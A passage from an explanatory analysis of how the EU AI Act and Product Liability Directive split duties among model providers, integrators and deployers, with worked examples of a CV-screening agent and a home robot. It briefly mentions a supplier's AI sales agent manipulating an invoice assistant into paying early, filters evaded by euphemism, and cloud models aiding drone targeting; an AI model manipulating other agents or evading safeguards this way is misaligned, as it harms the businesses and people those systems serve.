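Cloud-only delivery rules out weapons that carry the model on board and use it without any outside connection. This limit doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, and an engineer can check it by finding out where the weights are. However, a model in the cloud could still contribute to an attack in other ways.

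A drone with a radio link can send pictures to the cloud and receive the position of a target. The reply may take several seconds, which is too slow for steering but could be fast enough for choosing a parked vehicle as a target while the onboard controller does the flying. If the link is the only obstacle to this use, a better radio would remove that obstacle.

The model could also contribute before the drone takes off. It might rank possible targets the day before, or write targeting software that then runs on the drone without the model. Anthropic's ban on developing software for weapons covers this case, but a restriction on where the model runs doesn't, because the model needs access only to a programmer's computer.

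The provider can also change its decision to keep the model in its own cloud. It might install a copy in a customer's data centre, perhaps because the customer handles secret information and offers a large contract. The provider would then lose the technical limit and much of its ability to see how the customer used the model. A promise never to do this would be another contractual or voluntary commitment.

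A technical limit is stronger for the narrow claim it covers, because the customer can't get round it by ignoring the terms. A contract can cover much more. It can distinguish a drone that looks for lost hikers from one that carries a bomb, even though both may send the model similar pictures, but it is hard for the model provider to find out which one the customer has built.

Anthropic's rule for machines uses a contract to require a limit in the equipment. Once fitted, the limit works even if the model makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it. To rely on that limit in a safety argument, a provider would need evidence that integrators had fitted it. It could ask for a short video in which somebody orders the warehouse arm to move too fast and then unplugs the network cable, much as OpenAI once asked developers to film their applications handling an inappropriate request. A later software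 update could remove the limit, so the integrator would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the controller.

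## What does the EU AI Act ask of each company in the chain?

The EU's AI Act binds companies even if they have no contract with each other, and public authorities can fine them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. When one company trains a model and another connects it to tools, each has its own set of rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of the duties between these companies and postponed many others.

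### One CV-screening agent and three companies

Suppose a recruitment software company buys access to a general-purpose model through an API and builds an agent that screens job applications. The agent opens each CV, compares it with the job advertisement, scores the applicant and drafts an invitation or rejection email. A wholesaler buys this agent to fill vacancies in its warehouse.

The company that trained the model is the model provider. The recruitment company is the system provider, because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The wholesaler is the deployer. The Act's opening articles, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

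The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The others serve one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. An Annex III system isn't considered high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, but this exception never covers a system that profiles people. An agent that scores job applicants from their CVs almost certainly profiles them, so it almost certainly can't use the exception.

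The recruitment company therefore has to manage the agent's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make sure it keeps logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company also has to make sure the agent is appropriately accurate and declare the accuracy figure in its instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a clear standard of right and wrong answers, which many of an agent's tasks lack. There is no agreed correct ranking of forty people who want a warehouse job, for example, so the declared figure may mean little. The recruitment company assesses its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for recruitment systems.

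The wholesaler has to use the agent as the instructions specify, keep the agent's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses such a system. It must also assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule the agent. If its personnel manager stopped looking at rejections, the wholesaler would probably be in breach. The model provider couldn't see this change, but the wholesaler could, and the law makes the wholesaler responsible.

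The invoice assistant has no such protection, because paying suppliers isn't on the Annex III list. The finance manager could switch off the clerk's approval without breaching any of these duties. The list is based on the harm a system might do to people's health, safety or rights, not on how much the model can reach. The Act may therefore impose few duties for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, even though it imposes many for one that only returns a score from 1 to 10.

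### What the model provider has to tell integrators

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information about the model to companies that intend to build it into their systems, and to keep that information up to date. The information must let an integrator understand what the model can and can't do and meet its own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

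An annex sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and how the model can interact with outside hardware and software. If the recruitment company doesn't know how much text the model accepts, for example, its program might cut off the last pages of a long CV, and an applicant with thirty years of experience could get a low score. But the annex doesn't require the model provider to test how fairly the model treats job applicants, so the recruitment company has to find that out itself.

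This information goes only from the model provider to the integrator. Article 53(1)(b) does not oblige the recruitment company to tell the model provider that its agent can read a mailbox or send rejections. The wholesaler must tell the recruitment company about risks it notices, and the recruitment company must monitor how its agent performs after the sale, but neither has a general duty to pass any of this on to the model provider. The Act's disclosure rules therefore give a provider very little evidence for a claim that its model lacks some kind of access.

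### Affordances as a source of systemic risk

Article 55 places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". This is risk that comes from especially advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market or the public, and can spread widely along the value chain. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

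A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can do this. Its Appendix 1.3.3 lists "model affordances" among the possible sources of systemic risk, alongside the model's own capabilities and tendencies. These affordances include access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight, and the number of businesses and people using the model. Integrators and deployers largely decide these things, but a provider that follows the Code must still consider them when it assesses systemic risk. Appendix 3.2 also covers them in its rules on testing.

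The recitals of the European Union's 2026 amendment say that the Act's codes of practice have limited legal effect and don't grant a presumption of conformity with the Act. To show that it complies with the Act, a provider can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that compliance with the Code does create a presumption of conformity.

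The CV-screening agent would probably not appear in a systemic risk assessment. Providers that follow the Code must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, but only those that are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. Unfair rejection of applicants is probably not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much older and weaker model could also do it. So the rule requiring model providers to consider affordances covers catastrophes and leaves most ordinary harm to the companies further down the chain.

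### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose that instead of buying the CV-screening agent, the wholesaler uses a general office assistant it already has from another software company. If its personnel manager uploads forty CVs with instructions for ranking them, the wholesaler may become the provider of a high-risk AI system without writing any code.

Article 25(1) sets out three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise. A company becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk.

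The personnel manager has arguably done the last of these, though it isn't clear whether a page of instructions is enough to change a system's purpose. If it is, the wholesaler would owe everything the recruitment company owed in the first version of the example, including technical documentation for software it didn't write. The Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that explain in more detail when a company may become a provider.

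The rule on substantial modification comes closest to regulating access directly. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. The wholesaler could become a provider if it connected the recruitment company's agent to its own mail server, so that rejections went out before anyone read them. But the rule applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so adding a payment tool to the invoice assistant wouldn't trigger it.

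The recruitment company in the original example is the provider from the start because it built a new system on a model. It doesn't need Article 25(1) to become one.

### What the first provider then owes

When the wholesaler becomes the provider of the repurposed office assistant, the software company that sold the assistant stops being the provider of that particular system. In return, Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the wholesaler. The European Union's 2026 amendment spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

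- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk providers
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The software company might have to disclose that its assistant reads two-column CVs in the wrong order, a fault it knows about from other customers' complaints. It might also have to set up a test account where the wholesaler could run five hundred old applications and compare the results with its own past decisions. The amendment added breaches of Article 25(2) to the offences punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

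The paragraph doesn't apply if the first provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A software company that has written this into its terms doesn't have to give the wholesaler documentation, a list of failure modes or a test account.

The text strongly suggests that the duty does not bind a company that sold only a model. Article 25(2) refers throughout to the provider of an "AI system", and the Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act's recitals also mention APIs as one way of placing a model on the market, so selling access over the internet doesn't by itself turn a model into a system. The strongest evidence is in the amendment. Legislators rewrote paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 25 in the same point but put "AI model" next to "AI system" only in paragraph 4, which suggests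 that they left models out of paragraph 2 deliberately. None of the amendment's recitals explains the difference.

The line between a model and a system could still cause disputes. If a provider hosts web search, code execution and a service for running agents alongside its model, an integrator could argue that the package is already a system. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle such a question definitively.

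### What Article 25(4) adds

Because the recruitment company bought a model rather than a system, it has to rely on Article 25(4). This paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Breaching Article 25(4) can lead to the same fines as breaching Article 25(2).

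Paragraph 4 has no exemption for a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses. A model provider therefore can't avoid the duty just by banning those uses in its terms, although it could refuse to supply the recruitment company. The company would then have to look for a provider willing to sign.

The model provider would also learn from negotiating such an agreement that its model was going into a recruitment product, something it wouldn't find out through Article 53(1)(b). But the text doesn't rule out standard terms that every customer accepts with a click. If those were enough, the provider might learn nothing about the product.

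Paragraph 4 also covers suppliers of tools, with a large exception for anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the recruitment company downloaded from GitHub an open-source MCP server for reading mailboxes, the server's author might have no obligations to the company under this paragraph, even though the server gives the agent its access to the mailbox. Even a commercial tool supplier may not face fines, because they apply to breaches by "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention a company that only supplies a tool.

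In a longer chain, it is also unclear which companies must sign agreements with each other. When the wholesaler turns its office assistant into a recruitment system, it has no contract with the company that supplied the underlying model. Read literally, paragraph 4 could require an agreement between the two. In practice, the wholesaler would probably take its questions about the model to the software company, which might not be able to answer them.

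### Can a provider simply exclude high-risk uses?

The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose system, or another system with several purposes, counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission would look at the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation together.

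Excluding a use in the terms is therefore not enough if the provider promotes that use elsewhere. Suppose the office assistant's terms forbid using it for recruitment, but a video on the provider's website shows a manager asking it to pick the best of five candidates. Under the draft's approach, the assistant would be high-risk despite the ban.

The same paragraph may cause problems for large model providers, which also sell their own chat products. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies allow use in recruitment if a person reviews the outcome. If the final guidelines keep the current wording, a general chat product sold on such terms could count as a high-risk system unless its provider excluded recruitment and the other listed uses everywhere.

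The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company probably couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read the CVs, a second compare them and a third write the rejections.

Together, paragraph 12 and Article 25(2) mean that the duty to help rarely applies to a repurposed general-purpose system. If the office assistant's maker consistently excludes high-risk uses, its product isn't high-risk, but the maker has probably also "clearly specified" that nobody may make it so, in which case it owes the wholesaler no help. If the maker doesn't exclude those uses consistently, the product was high-risk before the personnel manager repurposed it, and the maker has the provider's duties itself. The duty to help would mostly matter for narrower products whose makers never considered high-risk uses. It could apply to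 the invoice assistant, for example, if somebody used it to rank applicants and its terms didn't mention such uses.

Under the exemption, a customer also has no right to the documentation in the one case where it needs it, which is when it ignores the exclusion and builds a high-risk system. Even if the software company knows that its assistant marks down people who took time off to raise children, and that the wholesaler is using it to choose staff, Article 25(2) would not require it to mention the fault. The wholesaler can't meet a provider's duties without that information, so it ought to stop using the assistant this way. But a company that has already ignored its contract may ignore the Act as well, and the applicants would be harmed.

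The exemption has a reasonable defence. Without it, a small software company would have to prepare documents and provide test access for a use it had forbidden, to help a customer in breach of contract. It might respond by making its terms vaguer or by selling to fewer customers. The company can also cut off a customer that breaks the terms, which protects applicants better than a list of faults. Of the three forms of help, though, disclosing known failure modes would take the least work to preserve, since the first provider already has the information.

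None of this has been tested. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. Businesses and others could comment until 23 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* On that day sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer private legal disputes, warned the Commission that the draft risked putting duties on the wrong actors. By late 2026 the Commission appeared to have published neither a final version nor the separate guidelines on Article 25.

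Paragraph 12 is also about how a provider presents a system, not what its customers do with it. A company could remove every mention of recruitment from its website and contracts while hundreds of customers kept using the system to rank job applicants. Its paperwork would support the claim that the system isn't meant for hiring, but it would be poor evidence that nobody uses it that way.

### Adding tools doesn't make anyone a model provider

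An integrator that changes a model enough can become a model provider too, with duties under Article 53 and perhaps Article 55. In guidelines of July 2025 on general-purpose models, the Commission set an indicative threshold for this. The modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model:

*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original)

Suppose the recruitment company trains a model further on 50,000 old applications of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. The original model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the extra training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 110,000 times as many.

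If the company then gives the agent tools for reading a mailbox, searching applicants' social media and sending rejections, the training compute doesn't change. It would also stay the same if the company connected the model to a bank, a laboratory or a power station. Williams and colleagues count companies that add scaffolding among those that modify a model, but the Commission's threshold doesn't take scaffolding into account.

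This is defensible as a rule about who has to document a model. A company can calculate computing power, but there is no agreed way to measure how much access a tool adds. A recruitment company that only wrote a mailbox tool also couldn't describe how someone else had trained the model. The Act is supposed to deal with the tool through its rules on systems. That works for the CV-screening agent, which is high-risk, but the invoice assistant falls below the compute threshold and outside the high-risk list, so its makers can add a great deal of access without taking on either set of duties.

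### The case for dividing the duties, and against it

Gardhouse and colleagues give good reasons for each company to do a share of the work. A model provider usually has more technical expertise and money, and some problems are easiest to fix in the model. If a model repeats private data from its training, for instance, one correction by the provider is better than thousands of filters written by customers. But the provider can't foresee every risk that arises when its model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. The companies that build and use the agent are better placed to spot those risks.

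Giving all the duties to one company would create other problems. The model provider could take responsibility for every hiring decision only if it could inspect its customers' systems and applicants' data, which many customers have good reasons to refuse. The wholesaler couldn't take on all the duties either, because it has the data but can't examine the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act's division rests on assumptions that fit agents badly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. The CV-screening agent could break all three assumptions within a year. In January it scores applicants. In April the wholesaler connects it to the office calendar, and it starts arranging interviews. By September it is choosing outside services for background checks, and the recruitment company's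 documentation no longer matches the product.

They also note that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which works badly when users don't control the source of the risk. The recruitment company could do something similar by stating in its instructions that a person must check every rejection, while its product lets the manager approve three hundred with one click. The Act offers some protection because the provider must design the system for effective oversight and can't just demand it from the customer.

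Gardhouse and colleagues think the amended Article 25(2) partly addresses the need to keep managing risk after deployment. It does even less for companies that build agents on a bare model, because it doesn't cover their supplier.

Supervision is divided as well. Under the European Union's amendment, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If a model provider sold its own CV-screening agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. In the example, a separate company built the agent, so the AI Office supervises the model, while national authorities supervise the recruitment company and the wholesaler. An authority investigating an unfair rejection may therefore need another authority's help to find out whether the model, the mailbox tool or the missing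 review caused it.

### What applies now and what comes later

Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of model providers, have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act on high-risk systems, which includes Article 25. That part applies to the CV-screening agent and other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

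| Company | Duties that already apply | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Information for integrators, and the Article 55 duties if the model has systemic risk | A written agreement with the recruitment company |
| Recruitment company | Support for its staff's understanding of AI, and disclosure that applicants are dealing with AI if the agent chats with them | All the duties of a high-risk provider, and written agreements with its suppliers |
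| Wholesaler | Support for its staff's understanding of AI | Human oversight, logs, compliance with the instructions, and notice to applicants |
| Maker of an office assistant that a customer turns into a recruitment system | The same as the recruitment company | Help for the new provider, unless the maker has excluded high-risk uses |

Until December 2027, an applicant whom the agent rejects unfairly has to rely mainly on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

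For high-risk AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment takes machinery out of the main high-risk rules and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by the same date. Article 25 would therefore no longer apply to the robotic arm in the wholesaler's warehouse, even if the arm used a high-risk AI system. Article 25 also isn't on the amendment's list of articles that the new machinery rules must reflect. Unless the Commission adds something similar, companies that connect models to heavy machines may have weaker rights to information from their suppliers than companies that use models to rank CVs.

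Older systems get further relief. If the recruitment company lawfully sells its first agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Adding a tool that rejects applicants without review looks like a significant change. But if the agent always had a setting for automatic rejections, and the wholesaler's personnel manager turns it on in 2029, the design arguably hasn't changed.

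## When must a provider answer for misuse it could have foreseen?

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that a product's maker did not intend but could have predicted. The term comes from machine safety. A worker who wedges open the safety door of a press to save a few seconds is misusing it, but press designers know that some workers will do this. The designer can make the press stop whenever the door is open and put the switch that detects the open door where nobody can tape it down.

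ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises the committees that write safety standards. Both define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer or supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Under ISO 12100, the designer should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain.

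EU law on consumer products takes a similar approach to who will use a product. The Commission's 2021 proposal for new product-safety rules, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)346*, covered products meant for professionals if consumers could use them "under reasonably foreseeable conditions".

Article 3(13) of the AI Act adapts the engineers' definition and adds interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, to human behaviour as a possible cause of misuse. If a supplier's AI sales agent emails the wholesaler's invoice assistant and gets it to pay early, that could be foreseeable misuse even though everyone at the wholesaler used the assistant normally.

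### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission says in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that misuse is "by definition, a use outside the intended purpose". The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Proving that it never intended a use therefore doesn't settle whether a provider must answer for it, because that is true of all misuse.

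Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. The remedies come in much the same order as in ISO 12100, with safer design first, then controls, then information and training. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information.

With the agent that screens job applications, one predictable misuse is a manager approving every rejection without reading it. The recruitment company could leave out the "approve all" button, or make the agent hold back rejections that the manager approved after only half a second. Either would be a stronger remedy than a warning in the manual.

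Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves a large gap. It doesn't cover a general office assistant whose maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. Almost anyone could have foreseen that a customer would rank applicants with it anyway. But because the maker excluded that use, it counts as misuse, and Article 9 doesn't require the maker to plan for it.

### Foreseeable in kind but not in particular

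A designer could list the likely misuses of a press in an afternoon, but nobody could do that for a general-purpose model. Its provider knows that some customers will connect it to machines and others to bank accounts or medical records, but not that somebody in Ghent will connect it to a second-hand robot next Sunday. Almost any use is foreseeable when described broadly but not when described precisely. The definition in Article 3(13) doesn't settle how precise the description should be.

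It can also be hard to say what counts as misuse of such a model. If a provider advertises its model for any task a customer can think of, moving a robot's arm is arguably part of the intended purpose.

### A hobbyist and a home robot

Suppose a hobbyist buys a wheeled home robot with one arm, strong enough to lift a full saucepan. The hobbyist writes a tool called "move_arm", connects the robot to a general-purpose model through an API, and asks the model to clear the kitchen table. The model provider's terms require separate limits on force and a qualified person who can stop the machine, much like Anthropic's rules for dangerous equipment. The hobbyist hasn't read the terms. A neighbour leans over the table as the arm swings round, and it breaks her wrist.

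The AI Act gives the hobbyist no duties as a deployer, because its definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 9 probably doesn't bind the model provider either, since it sold a model and not a high-risk system. But a court deciding whether the provider should have foreseen the accident would face the same problem of description, which it could solve in at least three ways.

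On the *foreseeable in kind* reading, it is enough that the provider could foresee people connecting its model to machines that can injure someone. The rules for robots in its own terms would be strong evidence that it could. The provider would have to take measures that work for home robots in general. It could train the model to ask whether anyone is nearby before it requests a movement, test the model with typical tools for controlling a robot arm, and put a warning in its guide to writing tools.

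The provider would then owe the same duty for ovens, boats and garage doors. A provider with an endless list of hazards would probably write a warning for each and do little else. A court could shorten the list by counting only the kinds of misuse that can cause serious injury, but that would still leave a great many.

Under the *foreseeable from known integrations* standard, the provider answers only for connections it knows about. These would include robots in its own developer guides and widely used public connectors, such as the drone tools Stein found. If the hobbyist had downloaded a popular connector for this robot, the provider would have to test its model with that connector and report any dangerous behaviour to the connector's author.

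The hobbyist wrote the tool at home, however, so the result depends on what counts as knowledge on the provider's part. The provider received the name "move_arm" and a description of the tool with every request. A simple program could search for such names, though it would miss a tool called "function_7". If only actual knowledge counts, a provider that searches its traffic takes on duties that a competitor that doesn't search avoids. Counting what the provider *should* have known would correct this, but a court would then have to decide how much of its customers' traffic a provider ought to examine.

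Under a standard based on past incidents, the provider answers for misuse only if something similar has already happened. It would have to collect accident reports, investigate them and make changes within a reasonable time. After a robot first breaks someone's wrist, for example, the provider might train the model to request only slow movements when the camera image shows a person within reach.

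This reading is the easiest to apply, and it doesn't blame anyone for a lack of imagination. But it gives the neighbour nothing if she is the first victim. It also brings back the problem of description, because somebody has to decide whether an accident with a warehouse arm was a warning about kitchens. Accidents at other companies should count too, since a provider that ignored another company's disclosure would have little excuse. Anthropic, for example, found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed a different one.

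The three readings can be combined if the foresight required depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Adding a warning to a developer guide takes almost no effort, so foreseeing the kind of accident is enough to justify it. Testing a model with a particular robot takes staff and equipment, so it makes sense for a provider to test with robots it knows customers use. Blocking a whole class of tools would harm many innocent customers, so a provider could reasonably wait for evidence of actual accidents, unless even one accident could cause unacceptable harm.

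### The ban on intimate images without consent

A new rule defines more precisely when a provider answers for foreseeable misuse. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives that date in its guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as does Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

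The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament each added a version of it in March 2026. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported during the negotiations that both versions already combined foreseeable misuse with insufficient guardrails.

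The final wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban, whatever it intended, if all of the following are true:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- a user can get that outcome without significant technical modification
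- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Foreseeability alone is therefore not enough. A company can keep selling a photo editor capable of undressing people in pictures, as long as its safeguards are good enough. But those safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse, including predictable attempts to get round them. A filter that blocks the word "naked" but lets through an obvious euphemism would probably fail.

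The regulation's recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider may therefore have to improve its filter when better ones appear. The recitals also list usage restrictions, but a clause in the terms of service would hardly prevent the material reliably by itself.

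The rule for deployers is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so generating such an image by accident doesn't break it.

Like Article 9, the ban applies to AI systems. If a software firm builds a photo editor on another company's image model, the firm is the provider of the editor and must make sure the safeguards work. It will probably want the model provider's filters and evidence of how well they perform. A company that sells only the model may fall outside the ban, although it could be best placed to train the model to refuse.

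Legislators could write a similar rule for robots, but two of its parts would cause trouble. The first is "significant technical modification". Someone who misuses a photo editor only types a sentence, whereas the hobbyist wrote a tool and connected a machine. If an afternoon's programming counts as significant, the provider would escape responsibility for most of what integrators do. The second is the safeguard. A filter can recognise an intimate image of a real person in the model's output, though it can't always tell whether the person consented. It can't tell from the output alone whether coordinates for the robot's arm are dangerous, because that depends on whether someone is standing there.

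### The EU's Product Liability Directive

If prevention fails, the neighbour may want compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the text read "after 9 December". The old law covers products marketed before 9 December, so the uncorrected text would apparently have left products marketed on that day under neither law.

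EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and they may not make the protection stricter or weaker except where the directive allows it. The neighbour would sue under her country's law, because an EU directive doesn't normally give one private party a direct claim against another. She could therefore be worse off in a country that missed the deadline.

The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It covers the neighbour's wrist injury but not the wholesaler's €4,800 loss, both because the wholesaler is a company and because money paid to a fraudster isn't damaged property. An applicant whom the recruitment agent unfairly rejected would usually have no claim either.

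Software now counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A provider that sells access to a model as a service may still be covered, because the directive counts a "related service" as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* gives the original proposal's reasoning that such digital services determine a product's safety as much as its physical parts do. A cloud model that a robot needs to decide where to move its arm seems to fit this description well.

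### Who would pay for the broken wrist?

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was added within the "manufacturer's control". This includes parts that the manufacturer adds itself and parts that it authorises or allows others to add. A robot maker has probably agreed to a connection with a certain model if it advertises its robot as compatible with that model, but probably not if it only left a port open.

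The table compares the hobbyist's robot with one that a company sells with the model built in. The entries are interpretations of the directive, which no court has yet applied to a case like this.

| Who | A company sells the robot with the model built in | The hobbyist connects the model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable if the robot is defective, even if the fault is in the model | Probably not liable for the model, but liable for any defect that the robot already had |
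| Model provider | Liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective | Not liable as a component maker, but perhaps liable for the model as a defective product in itself |
| Person who made the connection | The same company as the robot maker | Probably not liable under the directive, as the hobbyist neither sold the altered robot nor used it commercially |

The hobbyist could still be liable for carelessness under ordinary national law. But a hobbyist with a second-hand robot may have no money or insurance, so the neighbour has a reason to look for a defect in the model.

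A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that "can be expected to be used together with the product". This wording is closest to the second reading of foreseeability because it covers connections that somebody could expect. If the robot's camera had sent the model a clear picture of the neighbour and the model still requested a fast swing, a court might well call the model defective. If the model received only the position of a saucepan, it had no way to detect her, and the stronger complaint would be about the robot.

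Under a special defence, a component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If a robot company left out a force limit, the model provider could argue that the model was safe until the company connected it to an arm without one. An opportunity-based assurance relies on the same reasoning, but here the provider has to prove it with evidence about another company's design.

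Another defence is much weaker for model providers than for makers of machines. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within its control. An API provider keeps running its model after release, so the model stays within its control. If the provider learned in March that the model misjudged distances and hadn't fixed this by June, it couldn't rely on how well the model performed at release.

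A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so another company's published report of an accident would probably count against a provider that had never heard of it. EU countries may keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for specific kinds of product in the public interest.

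Contract terms can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive. The neighbour never accepted the provider's terms, but even the hobbyist, who did, would keep the right to compensation if injured. A court could reduce the hobbyist's compensation because of the hobbyist's own carelessness, but not the neighbour's, since the hobbyist is a third party in her case.

Companies can still shift the cost among themselves. A model provider could ask the robot company to promise to repay any compensation the provider has to pay, because the directive's ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person. The directive also lets a company waive its right to recover money from a small firm whose defective software it built into a product, but large model providers don't qualify for that protection.

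### Proving the defect

The neighbour would struggle to explain why a model chose one set of coordinates over another. Under the directive, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The provider may try to disprove either presumption.

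Disclosure covers only evidence the provider has. If the hobbyist's account had zero data retention, the provider may no longer have the requests from that afternoon, and the best record could be on the hobbyist's own computer.

A company's breach of a safety rule can also help the injured person's case. *Product Liability and Safety* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a breach of the EU's cybersecurity rules for connected products can help a court decide whether a product was defective. Rules about what an AI model can access could work the same way. If the law required an independent force limit on home robots, the neighbour would only have to show that the limit was missing and was meant to prevent injuries like hers for the court to presume a defect.

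### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

In the United States, the rules for component makers come mostly from state law. The best-known attempt to apply them to an AI model is a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate people. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

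The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that the founders left that November to start their own company. She claimed that the model behind the app was first built at Google, and that Google was therefore the maker of a component.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described two ways a component maker can be liable. It can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

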